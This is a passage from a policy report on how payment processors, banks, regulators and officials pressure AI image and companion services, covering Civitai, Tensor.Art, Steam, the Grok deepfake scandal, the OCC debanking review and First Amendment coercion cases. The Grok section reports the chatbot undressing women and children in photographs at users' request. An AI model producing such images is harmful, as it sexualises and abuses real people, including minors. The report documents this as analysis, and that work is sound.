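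Civitai was still a very large host a year later. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-hosting sites for models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. They counted 10,678 on Civitai by 31 May 2026, more than on any of the others. They included a model if any of seven sites' policies restricted its purpose, so the total doesn't show that the new rules failed. The largest category was sexualised poses, which are lawful in many countries and which some sites allow under conditions. The count does show that Civitai survived with a large adult catalogue, but not whether card payments returned.

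### Tensor.Art, and what the two sites removed

Tensor.Art, a rival that also hosts models and generates images, announced in the first half of July 2025 that it was "temporarily" limiting models, tools and posts related to pornography or real celebrities. It blamed pressure from payment processors, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). In May 2026, Wang and colleagues counted 781 models on Tensor.Art of the kinds they were looking for. Some of those models have nothing to do with sex or celebrities, so the count doesn't show whether the limits had ended.

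Both sites restricted several kinds of material at once, and the law treats them very differently.

| Material | Who restricted it | Where it belongs among the four kinds of seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people without their consent | Civitai, as part of its ban on all likenesses | Illegal in a growing number of places |
| Models that reproduce a real person's face | Civitai; Tensor.Art for celebrities | Legal product with illegal uses |
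| Pornography of invented adults | Tensor.Art; Civitai only for certain themes, such as incest | Legal but unpopular in many countries |
| Harmless pictures of real people, such as the Indiana Jones fan art | Civitai | Ordinary product, caught by a broad rule |
| Guns pointed at people | Civitai | Ordinary product, found on many film posters |

A processor could refuse the material in the first row simply by citing the law, but it would need a further reason to refuse the rest. The case for refusal is strongest for the models of faces, because the same file can put a politician in a cartoon or in a fake sex scene, and the site cannot control which once a user has downloaded it. If the site banned only sexual pictures of celebrities, users could still download the file and make such pictures at home. A payment company that wants no connection with those pictures therefore has some reason to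 ask the site to remove the file too.

Civitai removed real people's faces and kept most of its adult content, while Tensor.Art restricted both. Civitai's approach is easier to defend, because the danger to real people comes from combining their faces with explicit material, and removing the faces is enough to prevent that on the site. Tensor.Art's restrictions also affected artists who drew only invented adults.

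Some of Civitai's April bans are hard to trace to any published card rule. Visa's 2024 rulebook forbids computer-generated depictions of incest and of non-consensual sex, which would explain the ban on incest and perhaps the one on hypnosis. The same passage doesn't mention diapers or guns, which Civitai also banned. Those bans may have come from a processor's own policy or from confidential guidance, or Civitai may have guessed what a cautious processor would object to.

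### Steam and itch.io

Two game shops, Steam and itch.io, had similar trouble in July 2025, mostly over games unrelated to AI. Valve's Steam is the dominant shop for PC games. The much smaller itch.io lets almost anyone publish a game and set its price.

The campaign group Collective Shout attacked Steam in April over a game called *No Mercy*. In July it wrote an open letter to the chief executives of PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and three other payment companies, accusing them of profiting from games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Bounding Into Comics' *Valve Fires Back After MasterCard Denies Role In Steam Adult Content Purge* describes the letter and quotes the shops' statements.

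Valve had updated its rules for developers by 16 July to forbid "certain kinds of adult content" that broke the standards of payment processors, card networks and banks, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Valve said it had received notice that some games might violate those standards, and it stopped selling them.

Itch.io's payment processors included Stripe and PayPal, according to Biometric Update's *Should payment processors dictate online safety compliance*. The platform removed some games and hid from search every game that creators or moderators had flagged as sensitive, including games with no sexual content. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, who chairs the NYU Game Center, gave examples including *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game by her student Jenny Jiao Hsia about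 a teenager with an eating disorder.

Clark thought Valve and Itch.io responded differently because they differed in size. Valve removed hundreds of games rather than thousands, and few people defended the ones it chose. Itch.io's small team apparently had a deadline and no time to sort its catalogue. The team later restored games to the site's search results, so some of the harm was temporary. A small AI site under the same pressure would have the same reason to hide more than it needed to.

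#### Valve's account and Mastercard's denial

Mastercard published its denial on 1 August, and Valve answered the same day in a statement to Kotaku (2025).

| Question | Mastercard | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Did Mastercard deal with Valve? | It has not evaluated any game | It did not contact Valve directly, although Valve asked it to |
| Who wanted the restrictions? | Mastercard required none on game sites | Payment processors, after Mastercard had communicated with them and their acquirers |
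| What was the standard? | Whether the purchase is lawful | Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand |

The accounts in the first two rows can both be true. Mastercard could have reminded acquirers of its brand-damage rule without naming a game or demanding a removal. The acquirers would then have passed the concern on to processors, and the processors to Valve. Steam would have lost the games because of Mastercard's rule even though Mastercard required nothing of Steam.

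Valve's and Mastercard's accounts conflict in the third row. Valve says it told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute games that are legal, and that the processors rejected this as a standard. If so, the processors were applying a test that Mastercard says it does not use. Valve has not published the processors' messages, so this is only one side's account of a private exchange, though Valve does give the number of the rule involved.

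Steam and Civitai removed fictional incest within three months of each other. People had made Steam's games without AI, so AI did not cause the removals. An AI company that sells sexual fiction should therefore expect trouble with card payments even if it can prove that its model never copies a real person.

### Grok and the treatment of a large company

The image tool of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a much larger scandal in early 2026. Users of Musk's social network X were asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this sample it estimated that Grok had made 23,000 such images in those 11 days, according to The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM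 until Grok started making it*. The estimate implies that Grok made about 4.6 million images in total.

In separate research, Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, found that sexualised images made up 85 percent of Grok's output. Five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour over the period she studied, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, though the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Lawfare contrasts this with Google, which switched off image generation in its Gemini model after a much milder embarrassment over historically absurd pictures. The new restriction should have made things worse for the payment companies, because customers now had to pay for a subscription to use a previously free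 tool on X that had produced abusive images.

After xAI announced new safeguards, The Verge's reporters could still use Grok from a free account to make sexually suggestive deepfakes of real people. In April, NCOSE (2026), a campaign group against sexual exploitation, said NBC News had again found dozens of sexual deepfakes from Grok.

No card network or processor is known to have cut off X or xAI over these images, or threatened to. Most of the visible pressure was on app stores and xAI. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google* (2026), and state attorneys general wrote to xAI. Grok does not meet the definition of conditional access used for Civitai, because the company changed its product but nobody has shown that a payment company made it do so.

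At Visa's annual meeting on 27 January, Todd Russ, Oklahoma's state treasurer, presented a shareholder proposal asking for a report on how Visa manages the risk that its products help to sell sexual deepfakes, particularly of children. Visa had begun mailing the proposal to shareholders in early December, before the Grok scandal, so the scandal cannot have prompted it. In Visa's *Annual General Meeting* (2026), the general counsel opposed the proposal, saying that Visa strictly prohibits illegal activity on its network and monitors for it. The proposal received 8.09 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Online Sexual Exploitation at VISA INC*.

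#### Why X may have kept its card payments

Payment companies seem to have treated Civitai more harshly than X. Civitai lost its processor even after banning several kinds of lawful fiction, whereas X apparently kept its card payments while Grok made images that were probably illegal in many of the countries where X sells subscriptions. Mastercard could have applied its ban on illegal transactions to X without relying on the brand-damage rule.

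One explanation is that an acquirer earns far more from a large platform. Suppose a platform sells a million subscriptions at $8 a month, and its acquirer keeps 12 cents of each payment, the same proportion as in the earlier $20 example. The acquirer earns $1.44 million a year, so a $200,000 penalty would cost it about seven weeks' income from that merchant. For the small image service that earned its acquirer $6,000 a year, the same penalty equals about 33 years' income. These figures are invented, and a large merchant would probably negotiate a lower fee. An acquirer that follows its own interest will be far more patient with the large platform, even if it judges the two products to be equally dangerous.

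Size doesn't protect every platform. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) recounts that Visa and Mastercard cut ties with Pornhub in 2020, when it was among the best-known websites in the world, and that Pornhub removed millions of videos within days. But Pornhub sold pornography, for which card networks already had a category and rules. X sells a general subscription that includes image generation among many other features, so a bank can reason that the customer is paying for a blue tick.

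Musk's wealth and political connections may also have made payment companies cautious, but there is no direct evidence of that. The companies may equally have complained to xAI in private, and some of its safeguards could have been a response to such a complaint.

Enforcement was already uneven before X. Stripe once dropped Wishtender, a wish list and gift site that many online sex workers used, while AI porn sites that also broke Stripe's rules kept their accounts, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Those AI sites were much smaller than X. Stripe may not have looked at them yet, in which case whether a merchant kept its account depended less on the rule than on when somebody noticed the merchant.

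### What the published cases leave out

These cases became public because the businesses had many users who would notice a missing payment button or a vanished game. A small AI company that loses its processor may say nothing, since an announcement could scare off customers and the next processor it applies to. A company that removes a feature to keep its account has even less reason to explain itself. Processors also do not publish how many AI sites they review, so the known cases cannot show how often they restrict one. Ten cases in a year would be 20% of the sites reviewed if processors had looked at 50, but 0.2% if they had looked at 5,000.

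Reversals are just as hard to count. The nearest public example is a correction rather than a restored account. In August 2025, during a telephone campaign against the removal of adult games, some of Stripe's support staff told callers that Stripe also barred LGBTQ content, adult or not. When a journalist asked about this, Stripe said its staff had been "totally wrong", according to Aftermath's *Stripe Says Support Team Reps Were 'Totally Wrong' About LGBTQ Content Ban*. A merchant given the same false information in a private email might have removed lawful work and never learned of the mistake.

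How processors treat image sites is also a poor guide to how they will treat other AI services. A processor could require a voice-cloning or face-swap tool to get proof of consent for each upload. An AI companion service mostly invents its characters, so there is usually no real person to give consent, and a processor that dislikes the characters has to object to the fiction itself, as processors did with games on Steam.

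Civitai's former processor dropped the site for reasons that remain unknown. The only published explanation is Civitai's own, and its announcement did not name the processor. Civitai blamed a policy against lawful mature content, the explanation that reflects best on Civitai. The processor may instead have worried about the non-consensual images that journalists kept finding, or its acquiring bank may have told it to drop Civitai.

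Another possible explanation is that the processor left a day early to limit its financial risk, whatever it thought of the images. Civitai had just urged customers to pay for a whole year in advance. If the site had then closed, the processor or its acquirer might have had to cover many chargebacks.

The specialist processors that Civitai hoped would replace its old one were willing to keep talking to a site full of explicit images, but only if it removed depictions of real people, such as Harrison Ford.

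## Reputation risk and the refusal of lawful sectors by banks

A company that can no longer accept card payments can still collect money by bank transfer, as Civitai planned to do in 2025, but only if a bank will hold its account. Banks refuse customers for many reasons, and the most disputed is reputation risk, the fear that a customer will harm the bank's public image. When a bank closes a customer's account, or refuses or restricts services, critics call it debanking, particularly if the bank objected to the customer's views or lawful business.

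US regulators treated reputation risk as an official category for about three decades. In 1995 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it one of nine risks for its examiners to assess, alongside credit and liquidity risk, according to a history in the Federal Register (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, added it to its manuals in the same decade.

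Both agencies have since dropped reputation risk as a category, and in April 2026 they issued a rule against using it. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) defines reputation risk as the risk that a bank's conduct could harm the public's perception of the bank "for reasons unrelated to the financial or operational condition of the institution". This definition covers the risk that depositors leave because the bank serves a pornography site, but not the risk that they leave because they think the bank is insolvent, although the bank loses deposits in both cases.

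### How the labels blur

Suppose an AI companion service that sells explicit chat with fictional adults asks a bank for an account and a $200,000 loan to pay for computing.

| Risk | The bank's worry about this service | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | It may not repay the loan | Its accounts, cash flow and collateral |
| Legal | Its chat may break the law in a place where it sells | The statutes and the service's age checks |
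| Money laundering | Its many small foreign payments may hide criminal money | Ownership records and payment patterns |
| Reputation | A newspaper may name the bank as its lender | Very little, since the bank has to guess at public opinion |

The service takes nearly all its money by card. If its processor dropped it over the explicit chat, it would lose that income and probably default on the loan. The bank could therefore accurately cite credit risk as its reason for refusing, even though that risk exists only because the processor might object to the product.

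Bad press is just as hard to classify. A news story about users who model their AI companions on real teenagers would be both an embarrassment and evidence of a possible crime. If the bank closed the company's account the next day, an outsider could not tell which was the reason.

Damage to its reputation can also cost a bank money. Suppose a bank would earn $3,000 a year from serving a business, and a boycott would drive away 50 customers worth $200 a year each, or $10,000 a year. The bank should refuse the business if it thinks the chance of a boycott is above 30 percent. But it has no good way to estimate that chance. The OCC and FDIC say they know of no objective and reliable method for measuring reputation risk, and that the banks they supervise have not been able to explain how to measure it either.

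### The review of the nine largest national banks

In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to look for debanking. The OCC requested information from the nine largest national banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. The banks sent about 50,000 documents, with some 420,000 pages. The OCC also searched nearly 100,000 complaints, from its own database and other sources, for cases of debanking.

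In its preliminary findings of December 2025, the OCC (2025) reported that the banks had public and internal policies restricting nine sectors between 2020 and 2023. The table compares those sectors with the ones in the OCC's release of 14 October 2026 (NR 2026-90), which announced its report on the period from 2020 to September 2025. The October list comes from *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), a news summary of the release.

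| Sector | Who restricted it, according to the December findings | Named in the October release? |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic oil and gas | Most banks | Yes, as oil and gas exploration generally |
| Coal mining and coal power | Most banks | Yes |
| Firearms and ammunition | Several banks | Yes |
| Private prisons | Most banks | Yes, as detention facilities |
| Payday lending, debt collection and repossession | Number of banks not given | No |
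| Tobacco and e-cigarettes | Many banks | Yes |
| Adult entertainment | Divisions of some banks | No |
| Political committees and parties | Several banks, or divisions of them | No |
| Digital assets, such as cryptocurrency | Many banks | Yes |

Some of these policies went well beyond financial risk, by the banks' own account. One bank singled out sectors with "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". Another restricted activities it described as "not illegal" but contrary to its values. A division of one bank cited negative media coverage and activist attention to explain its restrictions on e-cigarettes. Banks more often cited financial crime as the reason for their limits on digital assets.

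Of the sectors on this list, adult entertainment matters most to AI companies, because it would probably include sites that sell AI-generated pornography. Some divisions refused to provide certain products to adult entertainment businesses, and others sent these businesses for extra review. One policy covered all "products and services of a sexual nature", which is broad enough to include a chatbot that writes erotic fiction.

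The OCC did not explain in its October release why it left out adult entertainment, payday lending and political committees. It introduced the six sectors it named as examples, so it may have just shortened the list. The administration is also more sympathetic to coal and guns than to pornography, which might have influenced the choice. Under either explanation, the banks could still have been restricting the three omitted sectors.

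No AI business appears among the nine sectors in December or the six in October.

### From written policies to refused customers

The review is good evidence that the policies existed, because the banks wrote them down and described several of the environmental ones in public reports. It is much weaker evidence of how many customers the banks turned away. Brown (2026) reported in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* that the OCC acknowledged it could not comprehensively quantify debanking or what it cost customers.

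The OCC counts extra review as a restriction, so the banks it counts as restrictive can differ widely in how many customers they refuse. If 100 AI image services applied to each of two banks, one bank might refuse them all while the other sent them to a senior manager who accepted 95. Both would count as restricting the sector, but the first would have turned away 20 times as many customers. Extra review can still do harm, because a small company may give up while it waits. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, made a similar point in *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026), saying that procedural frictions had "achieved the same result as a practical matter".

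The October report also describes individual cases, and the bank's motive is fairly clear in some of them. In 2021 PNC declined a line of credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. One employee wrote that the owners' public views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". Capital One turned away both supporters of abortion rights and a gun rights organisation.

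In a less clear case, TD Bank raised concerns about an anti-immigration nonprofit's views while considering it for a federal pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. Reviewers may also count too few political refusals if bank records have been altered. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later changed internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics.

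Bank of America's treatment of a private prison company is probably the best evidence of how subjective reputation risk can be. The bank tried to revive the relationship after Trump returned to office, although the company and its reputational risks had changed little.

In the case closest to the payment disputes over AI, a bank-owned payment processor closed the account of a merchant that sold pro-Trump merchandise (Mullick, 2026, *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*). A bank's attitude to a lawful product can therefore affect merchants that have never applied to the bank itself.

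Gould called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. That description fits the written policies and some of the cases, but the report is not irrefutable evidence of how widespread the discrimination was. Gould works for an administration that had accused the banks of debanking before the review began, and Trump has been suing JPMorgan Chase since January 2026 over the closure of his own accounts. The bank denies closing them for political reasons. The OCC announced no fines with the report.

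Banks can close many accounts for reasons other than reputation risk, so a raw count of closures used to measure that risk would include closures that had other causes. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 US consumers abruptly lost bank accounts in the months before June 2026. The experts it cites blame banks' reactions to the administration's immigration policies.

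### What the banks say

JPMorgan Chase told Brown that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it has improved its practices. The Bank Policy Institute answered for several other banks, which are among its members, and said that the industry supports efforts to prevent such discrimination. In early 2025, a Bank of America spokesperson told reporters, "We never close accounts for political reasons", according to Banking Dive.

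The banks and the OCC are partly arguing about different things. Bank of America's denial concerns closures and political motives. The OCC's findings also cover loans never made, extra reviews, and refusals based on a customer's line of business. A bank could truthfully deny that it closes accounts over politics and still have a policy against lending to gun makers. Citi had a firearms policy for its retail clients for seven years before dropping it in June 2025.

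The banks also blame their regulators, with good reason. JPMorgan Chase said that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. Until the April rule, one of the OCC's own regulations included reputation in a list of risks that a national bank "shall consider", which makes it awkward for the agency to condemn banks for having considered it. Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* describes banks as having to follow today's requirements while risking repercussions later from the same regulators for having followed them.

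That excuse explains some policies better than others. A bank told to manage reputation risk still has to decide which customers would embarrass it. The instruction does not explain why a PNC employee compared a borrower's politics with the bank's values.

The banks' other defence is that the law requires them to vet customers for financial crime. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify a refusal, but warns that banks could use them as a "pretext". A bank that refused the AI companion service could cite the service's foreign payments, and only the bank's internal messages would show whether anyone had worried about those payments before seeing the product.

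### Executive Order 14331

Trump's order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, prompted the OCC's review. According to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, the order directs federal bank regulators to remedy past debanking and prevent more of it. They must identify financial institutions whose past or present policies "require, encourage or otherwise influence" refusals based on political beliefs, religious beliefs or lawful business activities. The regulators had until 5 December to complete their reviews, so the OCC issued preliminary findings that month with much of the work unfinished.

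The order also requires referrals to the Attorney General for religious discrimination in credit, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC issues preliminary findings on its supervisory review of large banks debanking* (2025). These referrals are much narrower in scope than the review. A regulator's findings could include an AI company that was refused an account because it sells explicit fiction, but its case would not lead to this kind of referral.

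Much of the order's argument is about regulators rather than banks. It cites Operation Choke Point, an earlier federal campaign, as an example of officials pushing banks away from lawful industries. An executive order instructs officials, so it cannot by itself oblige a private bank to open an account. Regulators have to act on it through their own powers, as the OCC and FDIC did in April 2026.

### The April 2026 rule, clause by clause

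The two agencies published their final rule on 10 April, and it took effect on 9 June. Each clause prohibits an action by the agencies. The examples below apply the clauses to a bank dealing with the AI companion service.

| Subject of the clause | What an examiner may no longer do |
|---|---|
| Criticism and penalties | Criticise the bank, even informally, because the service might embarrass it |
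| Ending or changing a relationship | Encourage the bank to drop the service or alter its terms for the sake of the bank's image |
| Starting a relationship | Encourage the bank to accept the service for the sake of the bank's image |
| Views, speech and lawful trades | Encourage the bank to drop the service over its owners' beliefs or protected speech, or solely because its trade is lawful but politically disfavoured and seems to carry reputation risk |
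| Punishment | Take action designed to discourage, for political reasons, a lawful business that the agency or its staff dislike |

The agencies also removed reputation risk from their other regulations. Their definition of reputation risk applies whatever label a bank or an examiner uses, so an examiner cannot avoid the rule by writing "brand concerns" instead.

The general ban on reputation risk may protect an AI company that sells sexual material better than the clause on lawful trades does. Unlike the general ban, the clause covers only trades that are "politically disfavored" and applies only when an examiner objects "solely" on that ground. AI pornography may not count as politically disfavored, because people of all parties dislike it.

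Examiners may still raise credit, market and operational risk, which here includes cybersecurity and illicit finance. The agencies say examiners must not use these risks as a pretext for continuing to supervise reputation. But an examiner who disliked the companion service could ask hard questions about its foreign payments, and the bank would struggle to prove that the examiner's real objection was to the chat.

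#### The evidence behind the rule

The OCC compared its old reputation ratings with its record of bank failures. After accounting for each bank's overall examination score, it found that the ratings did not help predict which banks would fail. Formal demands that a bank fix a reputation problem had no predictive value either. The agencies add that they have never seen evidence of reputation risk as the main cause of a bank's unsafe condition.

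This supports the agencies, but not conclusively. If examiners made banks drop their most damaging customers, those banks might have survived because of it, which would make the ratings look useless. Bank failure is also an extreme measure of harm, since a scandal can drive away a bank's customers for years without bringing it down.

*Comment on Proposed Rule*, by the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, opposed the change and argued that examiners should be free to consider every risk. According to the Federal Register, some commenters blamed the bank failures of spring 2023 on damage to the banks' reputations. The agencies replied that the public had lost confidence in the banks' finances, which their definition of reputation risk excludes. That answer is convincing, because depositors who fear for their money are reacting to a financial problem. The failures are therefore poor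 evidence about the danger of serving a lawful but embarrassing customer.

Another commenter warned of an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor gets a bank to drop a business by claiming that the business threatens the bank's reputation. The April rule reduces this danger only when the pressure comes through a regulator. Customers and investors can still complain directly to the bank.

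#### The banks' own choices

The agencies state that the rule "only constrains agency action" and does not compel or restrict anything a bank does. A national bank can therefore keep a policy against AI pornography and cite its own reputation as the reason. The rule gives the refused company no claim against the bank. But the bank can no longer plausibly say that an OCC or FDIC examiner would object to the company on reputation grounds.

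Since September 2025 the OCC has also considered a bank's record on "politicized or unlawful debanking" when the bank applies for certain licences. The same record affects the bank's rating under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to encourage banks to lend in the communities where they operate. A bank that needs the OCC's approval now has a reason to drop any list of sectors it refuses to serve, even though no rule forbids such a list.

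Gould says that the OCC is not forcing banks to serve every customer and wants them to judge each one by "objective, risk-based criteria". He has also called fair access "a mandate" and said he is considering further changes to how the OCC supervises the largest banks. For now, a national bank that refuses an AI company over its image may displease the OCC but does not break the April rule, though there are proposals to create a legal duty to serve.

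### Why card networks and most processors fall outside

Neither measure stops Mastercard from enforcing its brand-damage rule. The April rule limits two government agencies, and Mastercard is a private company. Even if a card network counted as an "institution" under the rule, the rule would only shield it from those agencies' pressure. The network could still press its acquirers.

The executive order has a similar gap because it works through bank regulators. The OCC used it to examine nine national banks. Such a review can cover a processor owned by one of those banks, as the case of the merchant selling pro-Trump goods showed. But none of the nine banks owns Stripe or PayPal, and the review did not cover those companies' own lists of prohibited businesses.

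JPMorgan Chase is both a national bank and one of the largest US acquirers, so it is subject to OCC supervision and card network rules. If it processed cards for an AI image service, the OCC's rule would bar the agency's examiners from suggesting that it drop the service to protect the bank's reputation. Mastercard could still charge the bank $200,000 if the service made a sale that Mastercard considered damaging to its brand.

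This matters in arguments over who is to blame when an AI company loses payment services. A bank that acts on Mastercard's rule is protecting itself from a contractual penalty. The reputation at risk is Mastercard's, so the bank could correctly record its own risk as financial.

### The Federal Reserve and the consumer bureau

The April rule binds only the OCC and the FDIC, not the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. In December 2025 the Fed was conducting its own review under the executive order, according to PwC's *Debanking and FSOC systemic risk* (2025). A large banking group usually answers to the Fed for its parent company and to the OCC for its national bank, so a promise from one regulator does not cover the whole group.

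The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, joined in on the day the OCC's report came out. It will examine whether the same nine banks comply with consumer protection law, according to *U.S. to Probe Major Banks Over Alleged Customer Discrimination Based on Beliefs* (Ramos, 2026). Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) calls this one of the bureau's few actions under the current administration.

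The bureau may struggle to turn the OCC's findings into cases. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* points out that the initiative could run into the limits of the bureau's authority and its promise to avoid "novel legal theories". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, race, sex and certain other traits, but not by political opinion or line of business. It also concerns credit, so it gives little help to a company that only wants a deposit account. An AI company refused over its product would need some other law, and most consumer protection law is about individuals.

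### AI companies and bank accounts

The OCC's review is weak evidence on whether AI companies have trouble getting bank accounts. The sector policies in the December findings date from 2020 to 2023, when few AI companies sold to the public. The October report covers a longer period, but that period ended in September 2025. Neither document would include a bank that began refusing AI image services in 2026, and a bank that refused one earlier might have classified it as adult entertainment.

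Some of the policies could apply to an AI company without mentioning AI. One bank called for heightened review of clients with "negative media and/or controversy" in their past or present. Civitai would have met that description after the reporting on its users' images, and so would many better-known AI developers. Divisions of another bank required heightened review of customers that had faced demonstrations or blockades in the community. A company that builds AI data centres could fall under that policy if residents protested against its water use.

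Civitai's experience suggests that a company can lose its card processor and keep its bank. Civitai promised US customers direct bank transfers, so it presumably expected to have an account to receive the money. The evidence is one company's announcement of a plan, and Civitai was large enough to have more options than a start-up would.

Cryptocurrency may be a better guide than coal or firearms to how banks would refuse AI companies, because it was also a young industry with anonymous users and many foreign payments. Banks often justified restrictions on cryptocurrency companies by citing financial crime rather than damage to their reputation. If a bank refused an AI companion service for the same reason, the April rule would not stop an examiner from encouraging the refusal, as long as the concern about crime was genuine.

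## Government pressure applied through intermediaries

The April 2026 rule on reputation risk binds two federal agencies, but it does not stop a sheriff, a state attorney general or a state financial regulator from pressing a bank or card company to drop a customer. The main limit on those officials is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from suppressing protected speech, directly or by making a private company do it.

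The First Amendment restrains officials but not private companies. An AI companion service would therefore have no First Amendment claim if Visa chose on its own to drop it, but it might have a claim against a sheriff who intimidated Visa into doing so.

### Enforcing, warning, asking and threatening

Officials can pressure an intermediary in four ways that look alike from the outside. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, allegedly used all four on insurers that did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The middle column below draws on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), which assumed the NRA's account was true. The AI examples are invented.

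| What the official does | What Vullo did, on the NRA's account | A similar act toward a payment processor |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces a law against the intermediary | Obtained $13.3 million in fines from three insurance firms for breaches of insurance law | Sues the processor for knowingly handling payments for an AI investment scam |
| Warns it of a risk | Reminded insurers and banks to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA | Tells it that a new state law could make it liable for sales of undressing apps |
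| Asks it to act | Urged companies in a press release to join those that had already left the NRA | Publicly asks it to stop serving those apps |
| Threatens it | Offered Lloyd's of London leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups | Offers to end a licensing inquiry if it drops a lawful chatbot that writes erotic fiction |

Officials can normally enforce the law, issue warnings and make requests lawfully. These actions are hard to distinguish from threats because the official making a request often has the power to punish a refusal.

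### The coercion test in *NRA v. Vullo*

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 2024 that the NRA had a valid claim. A plaintiff in such a case must plausibly allege that a reasonable recipient could take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action, and that the official made the threat to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

To decide whether there was a threat, courts consider the official's power, words and tone, any mention of adverse consequences, and how the recipient reacted. No single factor is decisive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found coercion even though the Rhode Island commission involved had no power to punish anyone. The commission had sent a distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable and told him that the police had copies of the lists.

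Vullo had much more power, since she could investigate insurers, bring civil charges and refer cases for prosecution. At a meeting with Lloyd's executives, she allegedly said she was "less interested in pursuing" technical violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court treated an offer to overlook violations as no different from a threat to prosecute. Lloyd's agreed at the meeting to scale back its NRA business. The chairman of Lockton, another of the firms, had already told the NRA that Lockton would stop working with it to avoid losing its licence in New York.

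Part of the evidence of Vullo's purpose was that her demand did not match the violations. Some NRA policies were unlawful because they covered intentional crimes. But she wanted Lloyd's to stop doing business with all gun groups, although nothing suggested that the others had unlawful policies, and she allegedly offered to ignore similar policies unrelated to guns. An official concerned only with insurance law would have pursued those policies and left the other gun groups alone. The Court therefore held that real violations did not excuse her if she used them to silence the NRA.

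Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but warned that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since all law enforcement involves some coercion. Forcing a distributor to withdraw a book stops speech directly, whereas depriving a speaker of insurance does so only indirectly. She suggested that courts in cases like the NRA's might do better to ask whether the official was retaliating for the speech or would have acted the same way without it. Card payments probably fall between the book and insurance examples. A processor doesn't publish an AI company's images, but a company that sells images one at a time can't sell many without a processor.

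The NRA won no damages from Vullo despite its victory. In July 2025 a federal appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court cited the "markedly attenuated link" between action against the insurers and the NRA's speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official who did the same today would probably find it harder to argue that the law was unclear. Qualified immunity also doesn't prevent a court from ordering an official to stop.

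### The sheriff who wrote to Visa and Mastercard

The closest precedent for AI companies is a 2015 case about card payments. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. He had already sued its rival Craigslist over similar advertisements and lost. This time he wrote to the chief executives and boards of Visa and Mastercard, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards on sites like Backpage. Both companies cut off the whole site, although adult advertisements were one of its eleven categories.

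Backpage sued the sheriff, Thomas J. Dart, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. Posner wrote the opinion in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart* (2015), which the Supreme Court later cited in *Vullo*.

Dart could not take official action against the card companies himself, but he could refer them to agencies with that power. He had already urged the FBI and a postal inspector to investigate Backpage's other payment methods.

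He cited the federal money-laundering law and demanded a contact at each company within a week. One of his staff had earlier proposed sending the companies "reminders" of their own potential liability. A warning about legal liability can therefore serve as a threat, even if it is phrased as information.

Both companies complied within days. A Visa representative later swore that the company had never felt threatened, but one Visa employee had told another that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

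Dart's demand went far beyond stopping illegal sales, because it called for an end to card payments for every advertisement on the site, including those for flats and pets.

The lower court had accepted most of this but thought the companies might have left for their own business reasons. Posner replied that they had known for years what Backpage sold and had not acted on complaints from private citizens. He argued that if courts accepted the companies' explanation, an official could escape liability by mixing threats with moral criticism, because a company would rather say it acted on principle than admit it was afraid. The same reasoning applies to a card network that says it dropped an AI service because of its own standards.

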